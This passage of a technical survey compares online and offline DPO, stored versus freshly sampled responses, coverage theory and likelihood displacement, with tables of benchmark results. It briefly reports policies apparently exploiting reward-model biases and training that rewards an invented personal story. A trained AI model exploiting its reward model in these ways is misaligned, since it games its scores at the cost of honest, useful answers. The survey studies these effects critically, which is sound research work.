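| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new responses every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved roughly half the improvement of fully online DPO. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates was enough to obtain the rest. For user requests, refreshing every 100 updates made training unstable, and refreshing every 10 updates matched online DPO on AlpacaEval but not on Arena-Hard.

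This tolerance for old responses is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm. It seems harder to reconcile with Tajwar and colleagues' PPO runs, in which samples only a few updates old slowed learning. But the number of updates is a poor way to compare the age of samples across experiments, since one run may change the policy more in three updates than another does in 100. Tajwar and colleagues also measured the speed of learning, whereas the table gives final scores.

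Occasional refreshing also lets many machines generate responses in parallel while training continues, because the generating model does not change between refreshes. Kim and colleagues analyse this kind of batched training in their work on convergence rates. *OffSeeker* (2026) samples only once, for a research agent whose every response is a long series of actions. The fine-tuned agent attempts each task several times, and its best and worst attempts supply about 21,000 pairs for offline DPO.

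Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs may have had another advantage besides fresh responses. Some configurations updated the reference model along with the generating model, which loosens the KL penalty as in iterative DPO. Those policies could then move further from the starting model than an offline policy with the same β.

Online DPO on user requests alone produced large gains on AlpacaEval but lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Answers also tended to get longer during online training, which the researchers attribute to the reward model scoring longer answers higher. They selected checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward, but the reward model and the judge may share other biases. The study does not give the mathematics score of an offline model trained on the same requests, so it is unclear whether offline DPO would have reduced accuracy less.

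### Training on another model's responses

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, kept training offline but changed which model wrote the responses. In their main experiment, EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, in each of seven languages. A reward model scored the responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response scoring about two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. They then repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B, a smaller model, and again trained EuroLLM-9B on the pairs.

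The table gives the change in EuroLLM-9B's average EuroEval score after training on all seven languages together. EuroEval is a collection of tests of knowledge, reading and language understanding.

| Language | Own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
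| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |

EuroLLM-9B never gained more than 1.7 points from training on aya-3B's responses. Zhang and colleagues describe the difference from training on the model's own responses as sharp, but the measured difference is smaller than that suggests. Averaged over the languages, the model gained 0.4 points from its own responses and 0.2 from aya-3B's. With a separate model for each language, the averages were 0.7 and 0.1, but most of that difference came from Italian, which has only three tests. The largest gain from aya-3B's responses was in Danish, where they worked better than EuroLLM-9B's own.

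Zhang and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the model wrote the responses itself, not how good they are. Their experiment cannot separate the two, because aya-3B is a weaker model and its responses had lower reward scores. They also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM-9B at 0.7. The lower temperature makes aya-3B's 64 responses to a prompt more alike and probably reduces the contrast within each pair. A fairer test would use another model of similar ability, sampled at the same temperature.

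The same study found a case in which online training did worse. On the Danish tests, offline DPO with EuroLLM-9B's own responses gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept that gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the online policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline training used the reward model's scores only once, to build the dataset.

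Using an external reward model cannot by itself explain the Danish result, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used one for user requests and saw large gains from online training. They measured those gains with tests of open-ended writing, which is close to what a reward model scores. EuroEval mostly tests knowledge and comprehension, which training for a higher reward may not improve. The Danish online runs also drew only 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, and the researchers call the result suggestive because it covers one method and one language.

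## When stored responses work better, and how to mix the two

A weak model's own responses may be so poor that it learns less from comparing them than from a good public dataset. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found such cases by running the same experiment on several models.

Their main experiment trained three models for two rounds of DPO each, on UltraFeedback's prompts with β = 0.01. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through preference training, while Zephyr-7B (here a fine-tuned Mistral-7B) and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. A stored round used pairs of UltraFeedback's own responses. In a fresh round, the model wrote two new responses to each prompt before training began. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of pair, so a change of labeller cannot explain the results.

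The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Fresh | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Fresh, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 always gained more from fresh responses. Zephyr gained more from stored responses in the first round. In the second round, it gained more from fresh responses only if the first round had used stored ones. Phi-2 never did better with fresh responses, but its scores differ by little more than 2 points. With 805 instructions and a win rate near 5%, the standard error is up to 0.8 points, so Zephyr provides much clearer evidence.

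### Why a weak model learns little from its own responses

Suppose a weak model answers a prompt well 2% of the time. If it writes two responses to each prompt, only 4% of the pairs have one good and one bad answer, and nearly all the rest have two bad ones. If 40% of the stored responses are good, 48% of random stored pairs have one of each. Once the model also answers well 40% of the time, its own pairs have one of each just as often, and they also include the mistakes it currently makes.

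A model's own responses also tend to be alike. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) mentions reports that they often start with the same words, whereas UltraFeedback's responses come from many models of different ability.

Drawing more samples helps. The weak model has a 4% chance of producing at least one good answer in two attempts, but a 15% chance in eight. Sun and colleagues' comparison put fresh responses at a disadvantage because the model wrote only two per prompt, while each stored pair included the response that GPT-4 had rated best of four, although PairRM then relabelled the pair.

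In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test on a similar fine-tuned Mistral-7B. They collected several responses per prompt from the model and from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from each source. Training on Qwen's responses still gave a clearly higher win rate than training on the model's own, so the small number of samples is probably not the whole explanation.

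### The two-stage hypothesis

Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, *preference injection*, the model has learned little about the labeller's preferences and needs varied responses. In the second, *preference fine-tuning*, it benefits more from high-quality responses. On this account, Llama-3 starts in the second stage, Phi-2 stays in the first, and Zephyr moves from the first to the second after a round of training on stored data.

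To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of who wrote the responses, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After correcting for length, GPT-4 Turbo preferred these responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones 58.8% of the time, but the two responses in each pair were more alike than in UltraFeedback. When used in the first round, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate only to 13.5%, about the same as Zephyr's own responses did. When used after a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs raised it from 20.8% to 29.3%.

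The first-round result suggests that contrast within a pair can matter more than the quality of its responses. But Sun and colleagues measure variety by the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, and two very different responses can be equally likely. UltraFeedback's pairs probably also differ more in quality, and according to the delta learning hypothesis, such differences can improve a model by themselves. Variety also doesn't easily explain Wang, Li and colleagues' result, since a single model wrote all their stored responses.

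### Measuring the boundary

Sun and colleagues also propose a test to choose between stored and fresh responses before training:

1. Take a sample of prompts, each with two stored responses. They used 2,000 prompts.
2. Have the current model write two responses to each prompt.
3. Ask the preference model to compare each fresh response with each stored one, which gives four comparisons per prompt.
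4. Train on fresh responses if they win more than half of the comparisons, and on stored ones otherwise.

The test adds about 3% to the compute needed for one pass over the data. The argument for it starts from an ideal distribution, in which the log-ratio of two responses' probabilities equals the log-odds that the labeller prefers the first to the second. The better source of training data is the one whose probabilities rank responses more like this ideal. Nobody can compute the probabilities for UltraFeedback's mixture of writers, so Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's. The three models did this in 84% to 97% of comparisons. Under this assumption, a source's ranking matches the labeller's whenever its response wins, so its rate of agreement is its win rate.

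Before any training, the models' own responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. Zephyr's figure rose to 66% after a round of training on stored data. Across these three models and two others, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases, though in four of those 14 the two sources' results differed by less than 0.6 points.

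The test failed for Zephyr after one round of training on fresh responses. Zephyr's own responses won 58% of comparisons, but further training on stored responses added 8.5 points, while fresh ones added only 5.5. With another loss, SLiC-HF, the test was right in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, training Llama-3 on fresh responses after stored ones, as the test recommended, cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. The researchers suspect that the loss function caused the drop, because it did not happen with DPO.

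### Do the stages explain the results?

Saying that a model is in the first stage because stored data works better for it only restates the result. The boundary test does make a prediction in advance, but it measures only which source's responses the labeller prefers. It ignores variety, which is supposed to matter most in the first stage. Llama-3's responses would almost certainly have beaten the untrained Zephyr's, so they would have been the better choice under the test, yet they worked no better than Zephyr's own. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can be in both stages at once, depending on the stored dataset and the preference model.

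Repetition may also explain Zephyr's second-round result. Both rounds on stored responses apparently used the same UltraFeedback pairs, so Zephyr had less to learn in the second. The two rounds are easier to compare if we convert the win rates to odds, p/(1 − p). The table gives the factor by which each dataset multiplied Zephyr's odds of winning.

| Training data | First round | After a round on stored data |
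|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's responses | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3's responses | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Zephyr's own responses | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Fresh responses and Llama-3's responses were each about as useful in the second round as in the first. Only the stored pairs became much less useful, which we would expect if Zephyr had already learned most of what it could from them. The boundary test's failure also fits this explanation, because in that run the stored pairs were new to Zephyr. A second round on different pairs of the same kind would help decide between the explanations.

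Llama-3 gained little from UltraFeedback even the first time, which repetition does not explain. A likely reason is that it already wrote better responses than many in the dataset. This explanation also fits Zhang and colleagues' experiment with EuroLLM-9B, in which the stored responses came from a weaker model.

### Mixing the two sources

A developer can also use both sources, as Pan and colleagues did when they replaced 10% of a stored dataset. Li and Khashabi trained each of two models on stored responses, on fresh responses and on an equal mixture, using the same number of pairs each time and a reward model to label them all. The table again gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

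| Model and prompts | Stored | Fresh | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The paper gives the mixture's average gain over the single-source runs as 6.03 points, but this figure matches only the Tülu results. The average across both models is 4.5 points. On eight other benchmarks, the mixture beat the better single source by an average of 0.4 to 1.1 points.

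Fresh and stored responses may suit different tasks. With Llama-3.1, fresh responses did better on AlpacaEval's mathematics and coding prompts, by 5.7 and 7.0 points, while stored responses did better on creative writing and personal recommendations, by 2.9 and 3.3 points. Open-ended prompts have many good answers, and a model's own samples may be too similar to cover most of them. But each category contains only a fraction of the 805 prompts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

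In *AIR*, He and colleagues instead put one fresh and one stored response in every pair. For each prompt, Tülu 3 8B wrote four responses, other models supplied four more, and an AI judge scored all eight. With the distribution of score gaps held the same, models trained on these hybrid pairs scored on average 1.4 points higher than those trained on purely stored pairs and 2.6 higher than those trained on purely fresh ones. After He and colleagues had improved how they scored and selected responses, switching to hybrid pairs added only 0.65 points.

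Hybrid pairs work well only if either source can supply the chosen response. A model trained on ordinary hybrid pairs averaged 29.4 across three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.4 when the fresh response was always chosen, and to 15.9 when the stored response was always chosen. The model had averaged 16.9 before DPO, so always choosing the stored response made it worse. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned to recognise the source of a response instead of judging its quality.

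Wang, Li and colleagues also got worse results when they always treated the stored response as the preferred one than when they trained on fresh data alone. They blame noise from rejecting fresh responses that were actually better, but they had removed every pair in which the fresh response scored higher. It is more likely that the model learned to tell stored responses from fresh ones. Pan and colleagues did use this arrangement successfully with their best stored responses, though the effect was close to that of training the model to imitate them.

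### Starting with another model's words

InCo-DPO combines the sources within a single response. A stronger model writes the first few words and the policy completes the answer:

1. Have the stronger model, usually Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write the first two to eight tokens of a response.
2. Have the policy continue from there, at a slightly lower temperature than usual.
3. Produce five responses per prompt in this way and score them with a reward model.
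4. Train with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

The aim is to raise the quality of the responses while keeping them close to what the policy would write. To measure closeness, Wang, Li and colleagues divide the probability the policy gives each token by the average probability of the tokens it would sample at that point. They take the geometric mean of these ratios over the response. A value near 1 means the text is about as predictable to the policy as its own writing.

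For Gemma-2-9B, this measure of closeness was 0.91 for fresh responses, 0.54 for Qwen's and 0.90 for the combined ones. The average reward was 0.147 for fresh responses, 0.151 for Qwen's and 0.150 for the combined ones. Borrowing a few tokens therefore gave most of the gain in reward with almost no loss of closeness. When Gemma instead rewrote Qwen's complete answers, the reward was 0.151 and closeness was 0.68, and DPO on the rewritten answers gave the same AlpacaEval score as DPO on fresh responses.

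| Model | Test | Qwen's responses | Fresh responses | InCo-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 35.1 | 35.2 | 37.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval 2 | 65.8 | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Arena-Hard | 54.6 | 56.8 | 60.8 |

Some of the gain may come from tuning. Wang, Li and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and prefix length for their own method, but used another paper's recommended settings when training on fresh data.

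A higher reward also doesn't always mean a better answer. One prompt asked the model to describe a time it had made a positive impact on someone's life. Gemma's own response explained that a language model has no personal experiences, and scored 0.08. When Gemma continued from Qwen's opening words, "A few years ago", it invented a story about tutoring a girl named Sarah, which scored 0.23. Training on this pair would teach the model to invent personal experiences.

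### Preference distillation

Iterative DPO usually has another advantage besides fresh responses, a separate preference model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to get the benefit of that model without sampling any new responses. Their method, DP3O, has three steps:

1. Fit a preference model to the stored pairs.
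2. Use it to estimate the probability p that the chosen response in each pair is really better.
3. Train the policy with DPO, but replace the certain label with a target of α + (1 − α)p, where α sets how much weight the original label keeps.

If p is 73% and α is 0.5, the target is 86.5%. The best gap in implicit reward for that pair is then about 1.9, whereas with a single hard label it has no limit.

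The preference model learns from the same labels but is less able to memorise them. When the researchers flipped labels at random, a DPO policy could memorise them completely, while a preference model built on the same network did no better than guessing. The preference model's probabilities therefore seem to reflect patterns across many pairs more than noise in any single label.

They tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data with Pythia-2.8B, using a larger reward model as the source of true preferences. The table gives average win rates against two baselines.

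| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 hours |

With clean labels, DP3O closed half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. With noisy labels, it did better than both. Iterative DPO uses the preference model to pick a definite winner among fresh responses, even if that model has learned almost nothing. With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO left the policy worse than before training. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O's gains over ordinary DPO were smaller: 2.5 points for Mistral-7B and 1.1 for Llama-3-8B.

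### What published recipes do

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in their use of fresh responses. OffSeeker learned only from its own attempts, whereas Olmo 3 learned partly from unjudged pairs written by two Qwen models, and Instella-MoE used the same type of data. Pan and colleagues describe another option, which is to sample a batch of responses from the starting model and mix it with stored data. Tülu 3 used this method in 2024, and it avoids the need to consult a judge throughout training.

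*Olmo 3* describes a second set of pairs, which a GPT model judged. The developers first tried to improve their previous preference data with responses from newer models, but this brought no gain. Results improved once they also made sure that the chosen and rejected responses differed clearly in quality. The judged pairs and the Qwen pairs improved different skills, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

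Sun and colleagues mention that Qwen3's developers trained the model first on other models' responses and then on its own. This order worked best for Zephyr, but Qwen3's developers used supervised training rather than preference pairs.

The stability problem that *Olmo 3* describes concerns response length, not the number of fresh responses. In both sets of pairs, the chosen response was often much longer than the rejected one, by more than 500 tokens in a fifth of cases. Reinforcement learning after DPO progressed more reliably when the developers had controlled for length during DPO.

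## What happens to responses the dataset does not contain

A preference dataset typically holds two responses to each prompt, though a model could write a practically unlimited number. DPO can make both of those responses less likely, and the lost probability then goes to responses that nobody compared.

### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure how well a dataset represents a policy's responses by the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of

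π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

where μ is the distribution that the stored responses came from. If the policy gives a response 20% of the time and the data source gives it 1% of the time, the ratio is at least 20. If it never exceeds some number C, then a reward model's average squared error on the policy's responses is at most C times its error on the data.

Song and colleagues take μ to be the reference model, as in the original DPO recipe. *Global coverage* means that the same bound C holds for every possible policy, including one that always gives the same response, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. *Local coverage* requires a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

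A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference model can still give some response a very large ratio of its probability to the reference model's. Suppose a policy gives one response 10% of the time, which is 22,000 times as often as the reference model, and keeps the reference model's proportions among all other responses. Its KL divergence is only about 0.9. Local coverage with a reasonably small C therefore has to be assumed separately.

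### Two compared responses and a third

Suppose half of the reference model's responses are stories in which the bear goes home (A), half are stories in which it doesn't (B), and none are gibberish (C). Labellers compare A with B and split evenly. Another policy writes A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10%.

Training has multiplied the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, 0.9, so their implicit rewards are equal and the DPO loss is log 2. This is the same loss as the reference model's, and the lowest possible with evenly split labels. The KL divergence, however, is

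0.45 · log 0.9 + 0.45 · log 0.9 + 0.10 · log(0.10/0)

and the last term is infinite. Under the penalised objective from which DPO is derived, no policy could be worse. A policy that writes gibberish 98% of the time, and A and B 1% each, also has the same DPO loss.

This is a simple case of a counterexample by Song and colleagues, who make it harder for DPO to fail by requiring more than the right difference between the implicit rewards of A and B. Each implicit reward, including the normaliser, must match the true reward up to a small error. If both are too low by δ, a share 1 − e^(−δ/β) of the probability is left for C. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 leaves about 10% and an error of 0.1 leaves 63%. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

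The KL divergence is infinite only if the reference model gives gibberish a probability of exactly zero, which language models don't do. If the reference model wrote it once in a million times, the KL divergence would be about 1.06, and the penalty at β = 0.1 would be only about 0.11. The DPO loss would still be log 2. Global coverage would technically hold, but C would be at least a million, and far larger for real responses of several hundred tokens.

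### Why reinforcement learning needs less coverage

Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. Song and colleagues prove that, with global coverage, the DPO policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times C√ε. The counterexample shows that no such guarantee is possible without global coverage. Reinforcement learning against a reward model has a guarantee of the same form, but C has to bound the ratio only for policies near the reference model.

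The proof requires the reward model's scores to stay between −R and R. The best policy for those scores multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β)/Z. This factor is at most e^(2R/β), so the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence is at most 20, but the policy could make a response up to e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely as the reference does. The guarantee may therefore be too weak to mean much in practice.

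The two methods behave differently because reinforcement learning uses a bounded reward and measures the KL penalty on fresh samples. DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning would also fail on their counterexample if the reward model could score the third response arbitrarily high, but developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. If a policy writes gibberish one time in ten, some will appear in the fresh samples and be included in the penalty. DPO evaluates the policy only on stored responses.

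The reward model learns from the same stored pairs as DPO, so the result doesn't depend on new judgments. The theorem assumes that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum for its reward model. For DPO, it shows that a terrible policy can fit the data, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Tang and colleagues' replay test also showed that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of online training.

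Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Each of these responses adds π₀ · t log t to the penalty, where π₀ is its reference probability and t is the factor by which training has changed that probability. This term is lowest when t = 1/e, which is about 37% of the reference probability. The sum over all responses cannot fall below zero, but the sum over the stored responses alone can, so the objective rewards making them less likely. If a response outside the dataset scores at least as high as the stored ones, the best policy gives each stored response at most 37% of its reference probability. In the bear example, gibberish would get at least 63% of the total probability.

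### Chosen responses that become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses both fall. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest test, they trained a model with DPO on one prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. Each response was a single token. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

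| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No with a leading space, Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of yes |

Displacement therefore doesn't require long responses or conflicting examples. The opposite meaning gained probability when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, because of how the model scores tokens. The network turns the prompt into a vector, the *hidden embedding*, and scores each token by the dot product of this vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

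Suppose two numbers describe each token, the first for how negative it is and the second for how emphatic. No is (1, 0), Never is (1, 1) and Yes is (−1, −0.5). No minus Never is (0, −1), because the negativity they share cancels out. A training step equal to this difference lowers the score of Never by 1, leaves No unchanged and raises Yes by 0.5. Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which favours No, but this may not be enough to stop No from losing probability to Yes.

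For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings along each response. Their similarity score, CHES, is the dot product of the two sums minus the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. When they trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, groups with higher scores always had more displacement, while training on pairs with low scores made the chosen responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

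*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises a separate argument for why training can make the chosen responses less likely. If these responses follow the reference model's distribution, the average of log[π/π₀] over them equals −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is never positive, so any change to the policy lowers their average log-probability. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues did, brings the reference model closer to this condition. Song and colleagues object that the reference model more naturally represents both responses in a pair. In that case, only the average log-probability across chosen and rejected responses has to fall, and the chosen ones may still become more likely.

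### Where the probability goes

After the first token on which two responses differ, each later token follows different text. From that point, DPO lowers the probability of each token in the rejected response with no matching increase from the chosen response. The token that was already most likely gains the most probability, which is mode-seeking at the level of single tokens. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland with finding this *squeezing effect*. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dialogue data, where both stored responses became less likely and probability concentrated on outputs the model was already confident about.

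In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) followed the process in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the data. The chosen responses first became more likely, then less likely, and the two missing responses gained probability. The effect was mildest when the chosen and rejected responses both started with a probability of 12%, which represented on-policy data, instead of 2%. But the pairs stayed the same throughout training, so the experiment only tests the effect of the initial gap between data and policy. As with single labels, the loss had no finite minimum, because the same response won every comparison for a given prompt.

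### When displacement helps and when it harms

If both stored responses are mediocre, a good policy should give them less often. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses described by two features: A is (1, 0), B is (½, ½) and C is (0, 1). The reward weights are swapped here because the printed ones make the best response one that is already in the data, contrary to what Song and colleagues intend. With weights of 1 on the first feature and 10 on the second, the rewards are 1 for A, 5.5 for B and 10 for C.

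Labellers compare only A and B, never C, and prefer B 99% of the time. A reward model that is linear in the features can fit these comparisons by giving the second feature a weight 9 higher than the first. C's reward then exceeds B's by as much as B's exceeds A's. If the reference model gives each response a third of the time, the best policy at β = 1 gives C 98.9% of the time. B falls from 33% to about 1%, although labellers nearly always chose it over A.

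In a larger test with 100 responses and 16 features, the dataset compared only 50 of the responses, and the best one was not among them. DPO and reinforcement learning both made the chosen responses less likely and the best response more likely. When the researchers removed the shared features, so that comparing two responses gave no information about any others, DPO still made the missing responses more likely on average, but it had no basis for favouring the good ones.

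Real models are somewhere in between, because they may generalize correctly or incorrectly from a comparison. The risk of generalizing incorrectly is greatest for tasks with few acceptable answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several reports that DPO tends to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to such problems are correct.

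DPO can also make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests, even when no label prefers compliance to refusal. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. The model already refused most requests, so for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals and a reward model chose the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

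The models had written these responses, so the cause cannot be that another model wrote them. Training on stored, human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also solved the problem. This filtering raised the refusal rate more than adding a supervised term that rewards imitating the chosen response.

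Such a term can keep the implicit reward of chosen responses steady without stopping that of rejected responses from falling. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, the chosen responses' implicit reward stayed within 0.08 of zero, while the rejected responses' fell to −14.2.

### Do uncovered responses move at all?

Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO step leaves the probability of a response unchanged if that response never appears in the comparisons, which looks like the opposite result. Their proof uses the same idealised setting as before, in which each response's log-ratio can move freely. This setting leaves out the requirement that probabilities add up to one and the network's use of the same parameters for every response.

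Restoring only the first of these changes the result. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 20%, the rejected one 60% and an uncovered one 20%. A training step multiplies the chosen response's weight by 1.1 and divides the rejected one's by 1.1. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 100% then raises the uncovered response to 20.7%. If the chosen response had started at 60% and the rejected one at 20%, the uncovered response would have fallen to 19.2%.

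| Assumptions | Effect on uncovered responses |
|---|---|
| Separate log-ratios, no rescaling | None |
| Separate scores, probabilities add up to one | All rise or fall by the same factor |
| Shared features or parameters | Each changes according to its resemblance to the stored responses |

Pan and colleagues' theorem is therefore best read as a statement about direct evidence. If the dataset lacks an excellent response, no term in the DPO loss raises that response's probability because of its quality. Any gain comes from rescaling or from the network generalising from other responses. Song and colleagues' counterexample concerns which policies fit the data equally well, not how a single step changes a policy.

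### Measuring the penalty on fresh responses

Song and colleagues' repair, *hybrid preference optimization* (HyPO), keeps DPO's stored pairs and adds fresh responses only to measure the KL penalty:

1. Compute the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs.
2. Sample two responses per prompt from the current policy.
3. For each fresh response, compute log[π/π₀]. This needs no label and no reward model.
4. Take a step that lowers the DPO loss plus λ times the estimated KL divergence.

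On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, HyPO improved the win rate while staying closer to the reference model:

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL, DPO | KL, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback, reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. This comparison is less controlled because HyPO also included a length penalty. Sampling makes HyPO slower than DPO, taking 18 hours instead of 3 for the Llama model. HyPO's win rates on summaries also remained below PPO's, so controlling the KL divergence doesn't recover all the benefit of online reinforcement learning.

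Pipano and colleagues change the penalty instead of sampling. Their SquaredPO replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest when a response keeps its reference probability. In effect, β rises for a response as its probability falls. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries with each method and had GPT-4 compare the results with the starting model. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one pass over the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. SquaredPO prevented the decline but hardly improved on the starting model. Chosen responses still became less likely, but less so than under DPO.

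### Reweighting the stored pairs

*Importance weighting* makes averages over stored data match averages over fresh data. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by

[π(chosen | x)/π₀(chosen | x)] · [π(rejected | x)/π₀(rejected | x)]

In the earlier example, training moved the policy from an even split between A and B to 90% A and 10% B. A pair that compares A with B therefore has a weight of 1.8 · 0.2 = 0.36. Such pairs make up half the stored data, so their weighted share is 18%, the same as their share among fresh pairs.

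The method is meant to restore the KL penalty. Near the start of training, the DPO loss contains a squared term that acts like this penalty when the responses are newly sampled from the policy. Nguyen and colleagues show that, on stored responses, the same term increasingly lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected responses as the policy moves away from the reference model. The weights correct this if the policy and the reference model can produce the same responses.

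Exact weights vary wildly for long responses, so Nguyen and colleagues capped them and got their best results with a cap of about 2.7. With a cap this low, the weights still phase out pairs the policy no longer generates, but responses that have become much more common cannot get their full weight. In their runs, the average weight fell during training, which acted like early stopping.

With Llama-3.2-3B on Anthropic's dialogue data, weighting raised the win rate from 71.1% to 74.0%, as judged by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2 the uncorrected win rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. In the bear example, however, the weights would not detect the gibberish, because no stored pair contains any. Every stored pair would get the same weight of 0.9 · 0.9, or 0.81.

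A new kind of response would appear in HyPO's fresh samples, but neither HyPO nor importance weighting measures whether it is good. HyPO's penalty depends only on how much more likely a response has become, so a brilliant story and a page of gibberish with the same log-ratio receive the same penalty. Importance weighting only changes how much each existing label counts. If the policy begins to tell the bear's story in verse and the dataset has no verse, someone still has to judge whether the poem is better.

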